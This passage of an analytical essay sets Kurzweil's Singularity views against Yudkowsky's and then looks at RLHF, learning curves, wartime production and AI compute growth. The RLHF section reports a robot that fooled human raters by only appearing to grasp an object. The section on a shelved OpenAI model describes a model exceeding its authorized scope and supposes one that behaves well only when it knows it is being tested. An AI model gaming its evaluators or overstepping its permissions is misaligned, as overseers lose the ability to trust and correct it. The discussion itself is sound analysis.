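In June 2002, a few days after the online chat, Yudkowsky tried to explain why Kurzweil never told anyone to do anything. Goertzel had suggested that Kurzweil popularized the Singularity partly to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky replied that Kurzweil only wanted to predict it, and that in all their conversations Kurzweil had responded to the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

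His explanation was that Kurzweil saw any role for individual action as a weakness in his case. If a speaker says that a particular action will improve the chances of a good Singularity, somebody will notice that the Singularity could go wrong, or fail to happen, if nobody takes that action. A speaker who wants to convince people that the Singularity is coming and will be good is therefore better off not mentioning such actions.

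A debater might plausibly behave this way, but the two positions are compatible. Vinge argued in 1993 both that the Singularity was unavoidable, if it was possible at all, and that people could still set its initial conditions.

Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil described ordinary industrial progress and called it the Singularity. In this picture, industry produces superintelligent AIs much as it produces faster laptops, and progress continues along the predicted curves. At the Foresight gathering that spring, Yudkowsky had asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. He recalled Kurzweil answering that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course.

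If Kurzweil said that, it is a strange answer. His model already includes faster computers helping engineers design the next ones, so he may have meant that AI is how the acceleration continues. But a million-fold increase in thinking speed should bend the curve sharply, unless something else, such as building factories and running experiments, limits the rate of progress.

This account of private conversations and public remarks comes from Yudkowsky, an opponent who wanted Kurzweil's audience for his own cause. He still thought Kurzweil's work was probably a net benefit, because some readers would go on to find the Singularity Institute. By 2007 his description had become milder. Reason (2007) reported that he divided thinking about the Singularity into three main schools, Event Horizon, Intelligence Explosion and Accelerationist, and the magazine named Kurzweil as the best-known Accelerationist.

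Kurzweil's own words support part of the complaint. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that he had first studied technology trends to time his inventions. That means planning around the trends rather than trying to change them, which is sensible for the owner of one small company. He again thought it unlikely that anything would derail technology. Yet on the same page he warned that even small delays in putting new technologies to use can condemn millions of people to suffering and death, and he blamed regulators for some of those delays. So he thought people's actions affect when a particular treatment reaches patients, even if they don't change the overall trend.

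The accusation that Kurzweil could not see a role for individual action fits poorly with his later behavior. Yudkowsky had said he would withhold his congratulations until Kurzweil either urged college students to enter relevant professions or put some money into brain modeling. Kurzweil's 2005 book doesn't quite meet either condition, but it cites Yudkowsky's safety work and argues for much more spending on defenses against dangerous technologies, chiefly engineered viruses. Kurzweil reported that he had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year. He also spoke at the Singularity Summit that Yudkowsky's institute helped to organize at Stanford in 2006, and he later sat on the institute's board.

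Kurzweil also went to work on AI. *Ray Kurzweil joins Google as Director of Engineering* (2012) quotes his plan to work on machine learning and language processing. He said he wanted to build practical systems that make a difference in people's lives, so even then he did not describe his job as building general AI.

### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) made activism part of the definition of a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky proposed a rough scale on which helping when a chance comes up counts for 25%, looking for chances 50%, and planning and creating them 80%. He admitted that for many people activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

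In a version revised in April 2001, he argued that people had to develop AI quickly to survive. He expected that nanotechnology, once developed, would lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He thought somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He did not want to delay nanotechnology with a ban instead, because he thought a ban would leave it to rogue states and terrorists.

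Even if general progress eventually produces AI, it could produce a nanotechnology weapon first, because Kurzweil's curves project progress in nanotechnology as well as computing. Someone who wants AI to come first therefore has to work on AI specifically. But this argument depends entirely on Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology, and no such weapon has appeared.

It also depends on the AI being kind. Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but had come to think the matter was more complicated. If intelligence brings goodness with it, the best thing anyone can do is build the AI quickly. Otherwise, hurrying may only bring disaster sooner, and somebody has to work out how to make the AI good.

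### Will the AI be us?

Kurzweil answered this worry in his 2005 book's chapter on the dangers of technology. He reported Yudkowsky's view that nobody could take back a self-improving AI, so its designers would have to get it right the first time. He agreed that no protection was absolute, but expected strong AI to emerge from many separate efforts. He thought an open market would accept or reject each small step, which would favor technology that embodied widely shared human values. People would also put the AI into their own bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

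He rejected a purely technical solution because he thought a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's precautions. In his view, the best strategy was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that the AI would inherit them. He admitted that this was vague and certainly not foolproof.

Kurzweil did want dedicated research to build a defense against self-replicating nanotechnology. He thought that once the machines began to destroy living things, people might have only about ninety minutes to respond, so the defense would have to be ready beforehand. Yudkowsky reasoned very similarly about AI. Kurzweil also asked for work on defenses against strong AI, increasing as the technology came closer, but he expected it to be inadequate.

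Yudkowsky's reply was to design the AI's goals. Kurzweil is right that a clever enough mind will get past a barrier, but it has no reason to try if it shares its builders' aims. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design features that would produce a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. He argued that AI psychology would probably differ from human psychology, and that some of the differences would depend on the designers' decisions. People who build an AI make these decisions even if they don't think about its psychology.

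In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later summary of his position, Yudkowsky described what he expected if nobody did the careful work. Researchers with only shallow insights would build an AI that could improve itself haphazardly. Each change would make it more capable, but some might also shift its values. Eventually it would become clever enough to guarantee that further changes would preserve its values, and it would keep whatever values it had by then forever. In his view, the safe alternative was an AI built with deep insight, whose values would survive a billion modifications in a row.

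A billion is a demanding number. If each modification independently has a probability *p* of corrupting the AI's values, the chance that they survive *n* modifications is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

For a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, the failure rate per change, *p*, has to be about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing could not establish a rate that low, so Yudkowsky wanted something more like a proof. The calculation assumes that nobody notices a bad change and reverses it.

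That assumption is the main point of disagreement with Kurzweil. The market can correct a product only if customers can notice the fault, stop using the product and get a better version later. If a self-improving AI locks in its own values, customers can't get a better version. Yudkowsky thought his core argument held even if the self-improvement took two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years. The argument would be much weaker if the process took thirty years and thousands of companies shared in it.

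*Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* argues that even if Kurzweil is right that AI will reflect its users, those users would at first be the wealthy and powerful. A society that fosters tolerance also contains people who want an AI for other purposes.

In a 2002 essay on AI morality, Ben Goertzel proposed giving an AI its values partly by explicit programming and partly by teaching it through experience. He also thought that some ways of organizing values were more likely than others to survive repeated self-modification. He later complained that people who worried about AI often went from showing that a catastrophe was possible to talking as if it were likely.

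The AGI-09 researchers also disagreed about the danger, but most of them thought it mattered who built the first AGI. Goertzel and colleagues asked them how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four respondents put the probability above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same probability for all three.

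### Learning from human feedback

The best-known attempt to make AI do what people want began as safety research. People often can't write down exactly what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies that aim to build AGI, described a method that lets people show what they want by choosing between examples of the AI's behavior.

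A simulated robot tries various movements, and a person watches pairs of short video clips and picks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The robot then practices movements that the reward model scores highly, people compare more clips, and the cycle repeats. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the total scores that the reward model gives to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer *A* with probability

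$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a written formula for a backflip, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because one question often follows another on the internet. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues had people write good answers and rank the model's answers, then trained the model on both. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original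 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar procedure for ChatGPT, and other companies adopted the approach for their own chatbots.

This history gives Yudkowsky some support, because people worried about AI's goals developed a tool that the whole industry came to use. But the tool spread because it made a better product, which is how Kurzweil said human values would get into AI. Companies trying to sell a chatbot that ignored its users' questions would have had a strong reason to invent something similar. In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already published a way to train software agents from human ratings, so that people could teach an agent without programming it. Safety researchers probably brought the technique to language models some years sooner, though it is hard to say how many.

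The method is also closer to Goertzel's teaching through experience, and nothing like the design Yudkowsky had in mind. It offers no guarantee about what the system has learned. OpenAI's account of the 2017 work describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people who compared the clips approved. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of behavior that only looks right. This problem gets worse as the work becomes harder to check.

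Human feedback also partly answers the question of whose values an AI will have. The values come from society, as Kurzweil expected, but through a small group of people who compare the AI's answers. An AI company chooses these people and writes the instructions they follow.

### A model OpenAI held back

By 2026 the leading AI companies had worked on these methods for years and had strong commercial reasons to want obedient products. That September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A model with this fault might, for example, be allowed to repair one program and also change another without permission.

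Such a case would be evidence against the idea that general progress brings good behavior, since the model would be capable enough for the company to sell but would still exceed its permissions. The company would have found the fault only because its staff looked for it, and work that aims to make AI go well is dedicated research. Kurzweil could fairly answer that a company would test for this anyway, since few businesses want to buy software that exceeds its permissions.

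He could also say that the company found the problem in time. It can withhold one model and change the next, as he would expect if AI develops in small steps. Yudkowsky's disaster, by contrast, requires a system that people can no longer correct. But the company can hold a model back only if its tests reveal the fault, so it would sell a model that kept within its limits whenever it could tell it was being tested.

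## Do technologies improve with time or with effort?

Kurzweil plotted the price of computing against the date, so readers can easily conclude that prices fall because time passes. If he had plotted the same prices against the number of machines people had built so far, readers would naturally conclude that prices fall because people build machines, and that they would stop falling if people stopped building.

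Each view has its own law. Researchers have turned Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about chips into a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost *c* of one unit of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

$$c = c_0\, e^{-mt}$$

Here *c*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* is the time in years and *m* is the rate of decline. The rival law is older. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on *x*, the total number of units people have made so far:

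$$c = b\,x^{-w}$$

The constant *b* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −*w*. Wright found that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling, which makes *w* about 0.32. He thought costs fell because workers got better at their jobs, wasted less material and used better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that Wright studied only how people got better at making a fixed design, not new designs.

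Moore's law makes more sense if it means that an industry gets much of its progress from outside, since taken literally it implies that costs would keep falling even if every factory closed. A solar panel factory benefits from purer silicon, better robots and cheaper computers, which improve whether or not the factory sells any panels. This is a small-scale example of Kurzweil's "many intersecting revolutions". Under Wright's law, by contrast, an industry's costs fall mainly through its own work, so people can speed up the decline by doing more of that work.

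### Why the two laws look alike

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that *x* = *x*₀e^(*gt*). Putting this into Wright's law gives

$$c = b\,(x_0 e^{gt})^{-w} = b\,x_0^{-w}\, e^{-wgt}$$

This is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. As long as production grows at a steady rate, a technology that follows Wright's law exactly also follows Moore's law exactly, so records of its cost can't show which law explains the fall.

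Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and annual production doubles every year. Then *g* is about 0.69 and *m* about 0.22, and both laws predict that the cost will fall 20% a year. If production growth slows to a doubling every two years, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 20% a year. Wright's law predicts 20% every two years, or about 11% a year, once cumulative production is also doubling every two years. After ten years at these rates, a product that initially cost $100 would cost $11 under Moore's law and $33 under Wright's.

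To tell the laws apart, we need technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and these are rare. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected between 10 and 39 years of annual cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few others such as beer. They fitted each law to the data up to some point in the past and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

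Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. Errors grew somewhat faster with Moore's law, by a margin on the edge of statistical significance. The technologies differed from each other about ten times as much as the laws did. The comparison also favored Wright's law a little, because it forecasts the cost at a given level of production, so predicting the price in a future year would require predicting production as well.

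The near tie arose because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The *w* that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology closely matched the *w* that Sahal's formula implies. They also tried a hybrid law in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production, but dropped it because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. This would be expected if the data could not separate the two causes, because the fitting procedure would then divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

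Short-term forecasts were worse when they used a law based only on the current year's production, which represents economies of scale. This suggests that people carry something over from past production, beyond the savings from running a large factory. But production rarely fell by much in this database, so the data could not test this strongly.

A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found much the same result. When one law's predictions were too high or too low, the other's were usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

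### Cheap because popular, or popular because cheap?

A worse problem with using Wright's law as evidence that effort matters is that people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. If costs fall for some outside reason, sales will rise, and a graph of cost against production will look as if producers learned to cut costs by making more.

The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of this. Suppose that outside progress lowers cost by a rate *a* each year, that experience lowers it with the true strength *w*, that demand rises by ε percent for each 1% fall in price, and that demand also grows at a rate *d* for other reasons. Someone who plots cost against cumulative production and ignores outside progress will then measure not *w* but

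$$w_{\text{measured}} = \frac{a + wd}{a\varepsilon + d}$$

Suppose experience has no effect on costs, so *w* is zero. Let *a* and *d* both be 10% a year, and let ε be 1. Production then grows at 20% a year while cost falls at 10%, so the measured *w* is 0.5. The researcher would report that costs fall 29% with every doubling of production, even though production had no effect on them.

To get around this, researchers need a case, such as a war, in which people bought far more of something for reasons unrelated to its price, and then bought less.

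### The wartime natural experiment

Between 1940 and 1942, US defense spending rose almost thirtyfold. American factories made roughly two thirds of all the equipment both sides produced in the Second World War. Generals ordered what the fighting required, and a 1943 review of military purchasing noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose quickly, leveled off and then fell.

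Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this as a natural experiment, a situation in which events happen to vary a cause much as an experimenter would. One of their examples is the M-20 armored car, which Ford started making in May 1943. Ford reached 400 a month by September, then cut production sharply by the following spring. Labor hours per car kept falling anyway. Plotted against cumulative production, they lie close to the line that Wright's law predicts.

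The researchers assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labor figures for 152 products, mostly aircraft, along with some ships and vehicles; the vehicle data came from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that the researchers found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for War Department contracts.

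For each set they estimated an equation with both causes in it. In terms of monthly changes, it is

$$\Delta \log c = -a - w\,\Delta \log x$$

The constant *a* is the monthly fall in cost regardless of how much a factory has produced, and *w* is the effect of experience. In the labor data, hours per unit fell by about 6.6% each month on average, while cumulative production grew by about 20% each month. With an estimated *w* of 0.217, experience accounts for about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall (roughly 0.217 × 20), and the time trend accounts for the remaining 2.2.

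| Data | Number of series | Average monthly fall | Share credited to experience | Share credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 (7 in the estimate) | 0.8% | 46% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version published in a journal, also credits experience and time "in roughly similar proportions".

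The contract prices are the weakest of the three. The researchers left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices had risen, and two totals that overlapped with the other series. When they let each remaining branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. They also had to guess how much experience factories had before the war, though only implausible guesses pushed the share attributed to time above about 70%.

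In this study, "time" covers everything that does not rise with production of the particular item, including new machine tools that the government paid for and federal research that grew very fast during the war. An even split therefore doesn't necessarily support Kurzweil's view and its opposite equally. In the labor data, the time trend alone is more than 2% a month, or around 26% a year, which is faster than any economy improves just because time passes. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures on research spending for each product, and they warned that this could have inflated both estimates.

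Gains from experience can also reflect better equipment and pressure to produce, not only practice on the job. Lafond and colleagues describe earlier work by Thompson, who found that economists had overestimated how much learning sped up wartime shipbuilding, and that much of the speed came from better-equipped yards. Mishina studied Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle and found that productivity stopped rising when the plant cut production. This is consistent with managers finding better methods because they urgently needed more aircraft, then no longer looking once the pressure eased. Lafond and colleagues did not see the same pattern across their much larger collection of products.

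The study shows fairly convincingly that a surge in orders can make a product's cost fall faster than it otherwise would have. This is evidence against the strong claim that effort has no influence on when technologies improve, but it does not show how strong the influence would be for chips. American factories mostly made large numbers of the same thing. Boeing, for example, froze the main design of the B-17 after building 134 of the nearly 7,000 it would make. A chip company makes most of its progress by designing a new generation of chips and learning to make them, so research matters most.

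### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law for chips is the best-known case of steady progress, and the amount of work behind it has been anything but steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the number of researchers working to improve chips with the rate of improvement. They found that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They divide growth into two parts:

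$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each researcher now contributes one eighteenth as much to it. To keep the trend going over about 45 years, the industry had to double its research workforce roughly every eleven years. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in the other industries, products and firms they studied.

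Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment that used a higher figure of 25 times as many researchers, objects to the word "harder". Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so chips are now about 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as many components to a given area as the one in the early 1970s did. It would be strange if that took no more people, and there is no particular reason to treat exponential growth as the default.

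This is a good objection to the claim that researchers have become less productive, since that claim depends on whether one counts percentages or components. But the objection also strengthens the case that effort drives progress. If exponential growth isn't the default, then the long exponential growth in chips needs an explanation, and the growing workforce is a large part of it.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large. An 18-fold rise over 25 doublings means that each doubling took about 12% more research than the one before. Suppose that the industry had kept its research workforce at the size it was in the early 1970s, and that a doubling that needs 12% more work then takes 12% longer. If the first doubling took 1.8 years, the number of doublings *n* completed in 45 years would satisfy

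$$1.8 \times \frac{1.12^{\,n} - 1}{0.12} = 45$$

which gives an *n* of about 12. Chips would be around 4,000 times as dense as in the early 1970s, instead of 32 million times, and would have reached roughly the level of the early 1990s. This probably exaggerates the effect, because large research teams duplicate some of each other's work and smaller ones would have wasted less. Even so, the date at which a given chip appears must depend heavily on how many people work on it.

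The workforce grew because companies could sell better chips, but the companies also coordinated their research. No company can make a new generation of chips alone, because each generation needs finer light sources, new chemicals, more accurate masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern) and new testing equipment from many suppliers in the same year. A supplier has nobody to sell to if its product is ready two years early, and it delays everyone else if it is two years late.

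In the early 1990s the US semiconductor industry therefore began publishing a shared roadmap, which later became international and continued until 2016. It listed the component sizes the industry expected in each future year and what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by then. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory. Researchers could see which problems were holding up the next generation of chips, and companies and governments could see where to invest.

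The roadmap based its dates on Moore's law, so from then on the trend was partly a target, as IBM's Randy Isaac had suggested. That helps to explain why progress stayed so close to schedule in the 1990s and 2000s. But engineers still had to find a solution for each red entry, and they would have missed the roadmap's dates if physics had not allowed one.

Almost none of the people who worked to make chips denser were trying to build general AI. They did it so that their employers could sell computers and phones. The history of chips is therefore strong evidence that progress takes deliberate effort, but weak evidence that the effort must be aimed at the application that eventually matters.

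### Weapons and the Pill

In the 1960s, two US government agencies sponsored studies of this question and got opposite answers. Both studies worked backward from finished inventions, listed the pieces of research that had made them possible, and asked why people had done each one.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined whether the Department of Defense's research budget was paying off. Teams of specialists studied 20 weapons and other military systems, such as the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Each team had about three months to identify the system's advances over the older one for the same job and trace them back to "events", in which somebody had a new idea and tested it. The teams found 710 events in total.

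Of these events, 61% were aimed at a requirement of a specific system. According to a summary by Chalmers Sherwin, who had overseen the project, nearly 95% had the broader aim of meeting some recognized defense need. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research that people do simply to find out more.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, sponsored a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Its researchers traced the events behind five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used for computer memory), and matrix isolation (a way for chemists to trap short-lived molecules in frozen gas). They found that about 70% of these events were "non-mission" research, done without a specific application in mind.

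Most of the gap between 0.3% and 70% probably comes from how far back the researchers looked, since differences between missiles and tape recorders alone could not produce so large a gap. Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For a weapon designed in 1960, this would be the 1930s, which Project Hindsight left out.

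The transistor is a good example. Several of the weapons depended on it, and the Pentagon's researchers counted the work on transistors among the most important groups of events. They wrote in their report that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the behavior of electrons in solids could hardly have invented it. But physicists had worked out much of that theory in the 1920s and 1930s, so the count leaves it out. Engineers in 1960 knew the theory from their university courses. Sherwin similarly said that undirected science reaches technology mostly through textbooks, handbooks and well-established theories, and he did not question its value over 50 years or more.

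Differences between Project Hindsight's and TRACES's definitions widened the gap between their results. Suppose a chemist at a defense contractor makes a new magnetic material, hoping that somebody will use it in a computer but with no particular machine in mind. Project Hindsight could count this as technology that answers a defense need, while a TRACES team could count it as non-mission research because she had no specific application. Each TRACES team also classified its own events without detailed common rules, so a team that read "specific application" strictly would have found more non-mission research.

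The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation each got results that justified their own budgets. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the Pentagon and accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective analysis. He is right that Project Hindsight had more careful rules, but they don't make up for the period it left out, and the Pentagon's own final report says that the study did not examine the role of basic science.

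The two studies are easy to reconcile if general knowledge builds up over decades and a directed effort then turns it into something that works. Kurzweil could point to TRACES and say that most of the ingredients of a new technology come from people who are not aiming at it. But *Project Hindsight* shows why those ingredients aren't enough. Sherwin and Isenson compared new weapons with those in use 10 to 20 years earlier and found that the improvement came from many innovations working together, only 10% of which had existed when engineers designed the older system.

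Many of the advances that a new system needed did not exist when work on it began. About 41% of the advances behind the Lance missile came after its development had started, as did about 60% of those behind the Minuteman II. Lance had gone ahead after assurances that all the necessary science and technology was in hand. The designers had extrapolated too optimistically from past experience, and they discovered what was missing only by trying to build the missile. Somebody who waits until all the ingredients of a general AI are available may have the same problem, because nobody can list them in advance.

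The Pentagon's researchers also described work that falls between research driven by curiosity and research aimed at a particular weapon, such as the Polaris missile. Four groups of scientific events, in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors, contributed to many different weapons. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems the design engineers were struggling with.

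Neither study can show how much sooner directed work brings an invention. Both started from technologies that worked, so they could not count a directed project that spent ten years and produced nothing. Counting events also gives a minor new alloy the same weight as the transistor. When a team made a crucial advance, another team might have made the same one a year later.

### Back to Kurzweil's curve

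Kurzweil was right to expect fairly steady progress in the price of computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with drift. This means that the cost falls by some average percentage a year, plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*. A forecast made τ years ahead from *m* years of data then has a standard error of

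$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The τ under the root comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and the other term comes from not knowing the average rate exactly. In 2001 Kurzweil had about a century of data and was forecasting 22 years ahead to the $1,000 brain-scale computer. If a typical shock is as large as a whole year's average progress, the formula gives an error of about five years in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found that a realistic model has to let one year's shock affect the next, which would make the real errors larger. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and the likely error in their forecast for 2030 was a factor of five.

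The formula also assumes that the average rate stays the same, and Kurzweil's date is very sensitive to that rate. Someone using Moore's law has no way to anticipate a change in the rate, while someone using Wright's law would at least know to check whether people were still buying more chips each year.

The shape of the curve is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's explanation, that each generation of a technology helps to build the next. Nagy and colleagues found that the costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines also fall exponentially, though more slowly, and cheaper beer does not help to build better breweries. A technology's cost can therefore fall exponentially without the feedback Kurzweil describes, so the curve for computing does not show that computing has this feedback.

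As Kurzweil said, information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Nagy and colleagues took this to suggest that Moore's law holds only approximately and over short periods, and that Wright's law may be much more accurate over long ones. If they are right, the acceleration in Kurzweil's graph is a reason to think that progress depends more on how many machines people build than on the date.

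Kurzweil could accept all of this and still tell the programmer that there was no single study to join. Under Wright's law, a buyer can speed up the fall in price only by adding noticeably to the industry's cumulative production. At Wright's rate of a 20% fall in price per doubling, a laboratory that adds 1% to cumulative production lowers the price by about 0.3%. No group trying to build general AI in 2002 could have bought enough to make a noticeable difference, but a group of companies that buys a large share of the world's advanced chips can.

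## How much of AI's progress since 2012 came from cheaper chips, larger budgets and better methods?

Cheaper chips explain only part of AI's progress since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest. Kurzweil's curve tracks how much computing $1,000 would buy each year, but training a leading AI model costs far more than $1,000, and developers' spending on a single model has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper.

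A little arithmetic separates the parts. Let *S* be the money developers spend on computing to train one model, and *P* the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys, or price-performance. The total number of operations, *C*, is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP:

$$C = S \times P$$

Better methods let developers get the same result with fewer operations. If *A* is the factor by which methods have cut the compute required since some starting date, then a model's "effective compute" is

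$$E = C \times A = S \times P \times A$$

In an example from METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same performance. The later model's effective compute is therefore four times as large.

Compute is the product of spending and price-performance. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each can be assigned a share of the growth. If spending rises 100-fold and price-performance tenfold, compute rises 1,000-fold. Spending then accounts for two thirds of the growth, because it supplied two of the three factors of ten.

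### From AlexNet to GPT-4

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on two graphics processors (GPUs) designed for computer games. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵. Training compute therefore rose about 40-million-fold in ten and a half years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from a research institute that collects data on AI, gives the rate at which chips became cheaper. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs in its data, and every 2.07 years for GPUs that people use for machine learning. Those rates are about 1.33-fold and 1.40-fold a year. At 1.35-fold a year,

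$$1.35^{10.5} \approx 23, \qquad \frac{40{,}000{,}000}{23} \approx 1{,}700{,}000$$

Cheaper chips multiplied training compute by about 23, and larger budgets multiplied it by about 1.7 million. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 18% of the growth and budgets for 82%. These shares hardly change if the chip factor is 19, as the slower of the two measured rates implies, or 34, as the faster one implies.

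The chip factor could be too low for another reason. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such figures assume 32-bit arithmetic, while developers now usually train models with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The figures also leave out electricity and cooling. If lower precision meant that a dollar bought ten times as much computation, chips would have supplied a factor of about 230 and budgets about 170,000, and the chips' share would rise to 31%.

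A buyer with AlexNet's budget could have afforded about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2023, less than a millionth of what GPT-4 used. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) used roughly that much compute for its largest models and called the experiment extremely small. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, this buyer would reach GPT-4's compute in about 2071. The tenfold gain from lower precision would bring the date forward by less than eight years.

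This is evidence against the idea that AI developers only had to wait for computers to get cheaper. Someone had to repeatedly decide to spend more. GPU price-performance has also improved much more slowly than Kurzweil projected in 2001, when he thought the doubling time had fallen to about a year.

### Bringing the comparison up to 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold), and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute, although the periods differ and the match is partly luck. At these rates, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute and larger budgets for about three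 quarters.

The 1.49 figure is an average over the chips companies bought, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI found that price-performance barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Individual chips have become more expensive, but their speed has grown faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast.

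The price also depends on who is buying. Google designs its own chips and pays its manufacturing partners for them, so it avoids Nvidia's profit margin. In late 2025, Google got about two and a half times as much performance per dollar from one of these chips as another company got from an Nvidia GB300. Part of that gap comes from Google's decision to make chips for itself rather than from a general fall in the cost of computing.

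Some of the extra spending has gone on running chips for longer rather than on using more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This cannot go on for long, because a run of more than about nine months is probably a waste of money when a company could start later with better chips and methods. At the current rate, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027.

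The total supply of chips may become another limit. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, only half as fast as the training compute of the largest models. Developers can sustain this difference for a while by giving their biggest models a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, had the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a billion times AlexNet's compute. If the compute a dollar buys grew 1.35-fold a year, cheaper chips contributed a factor of about 47 and larger budgets a factor of about 21 million. By 2026, AlexNet's budget could buy between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of what Grok 4 used.

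Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 to the newest models would be risky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If so, something other than more training compute caused that improvement.

### How to measure a better method

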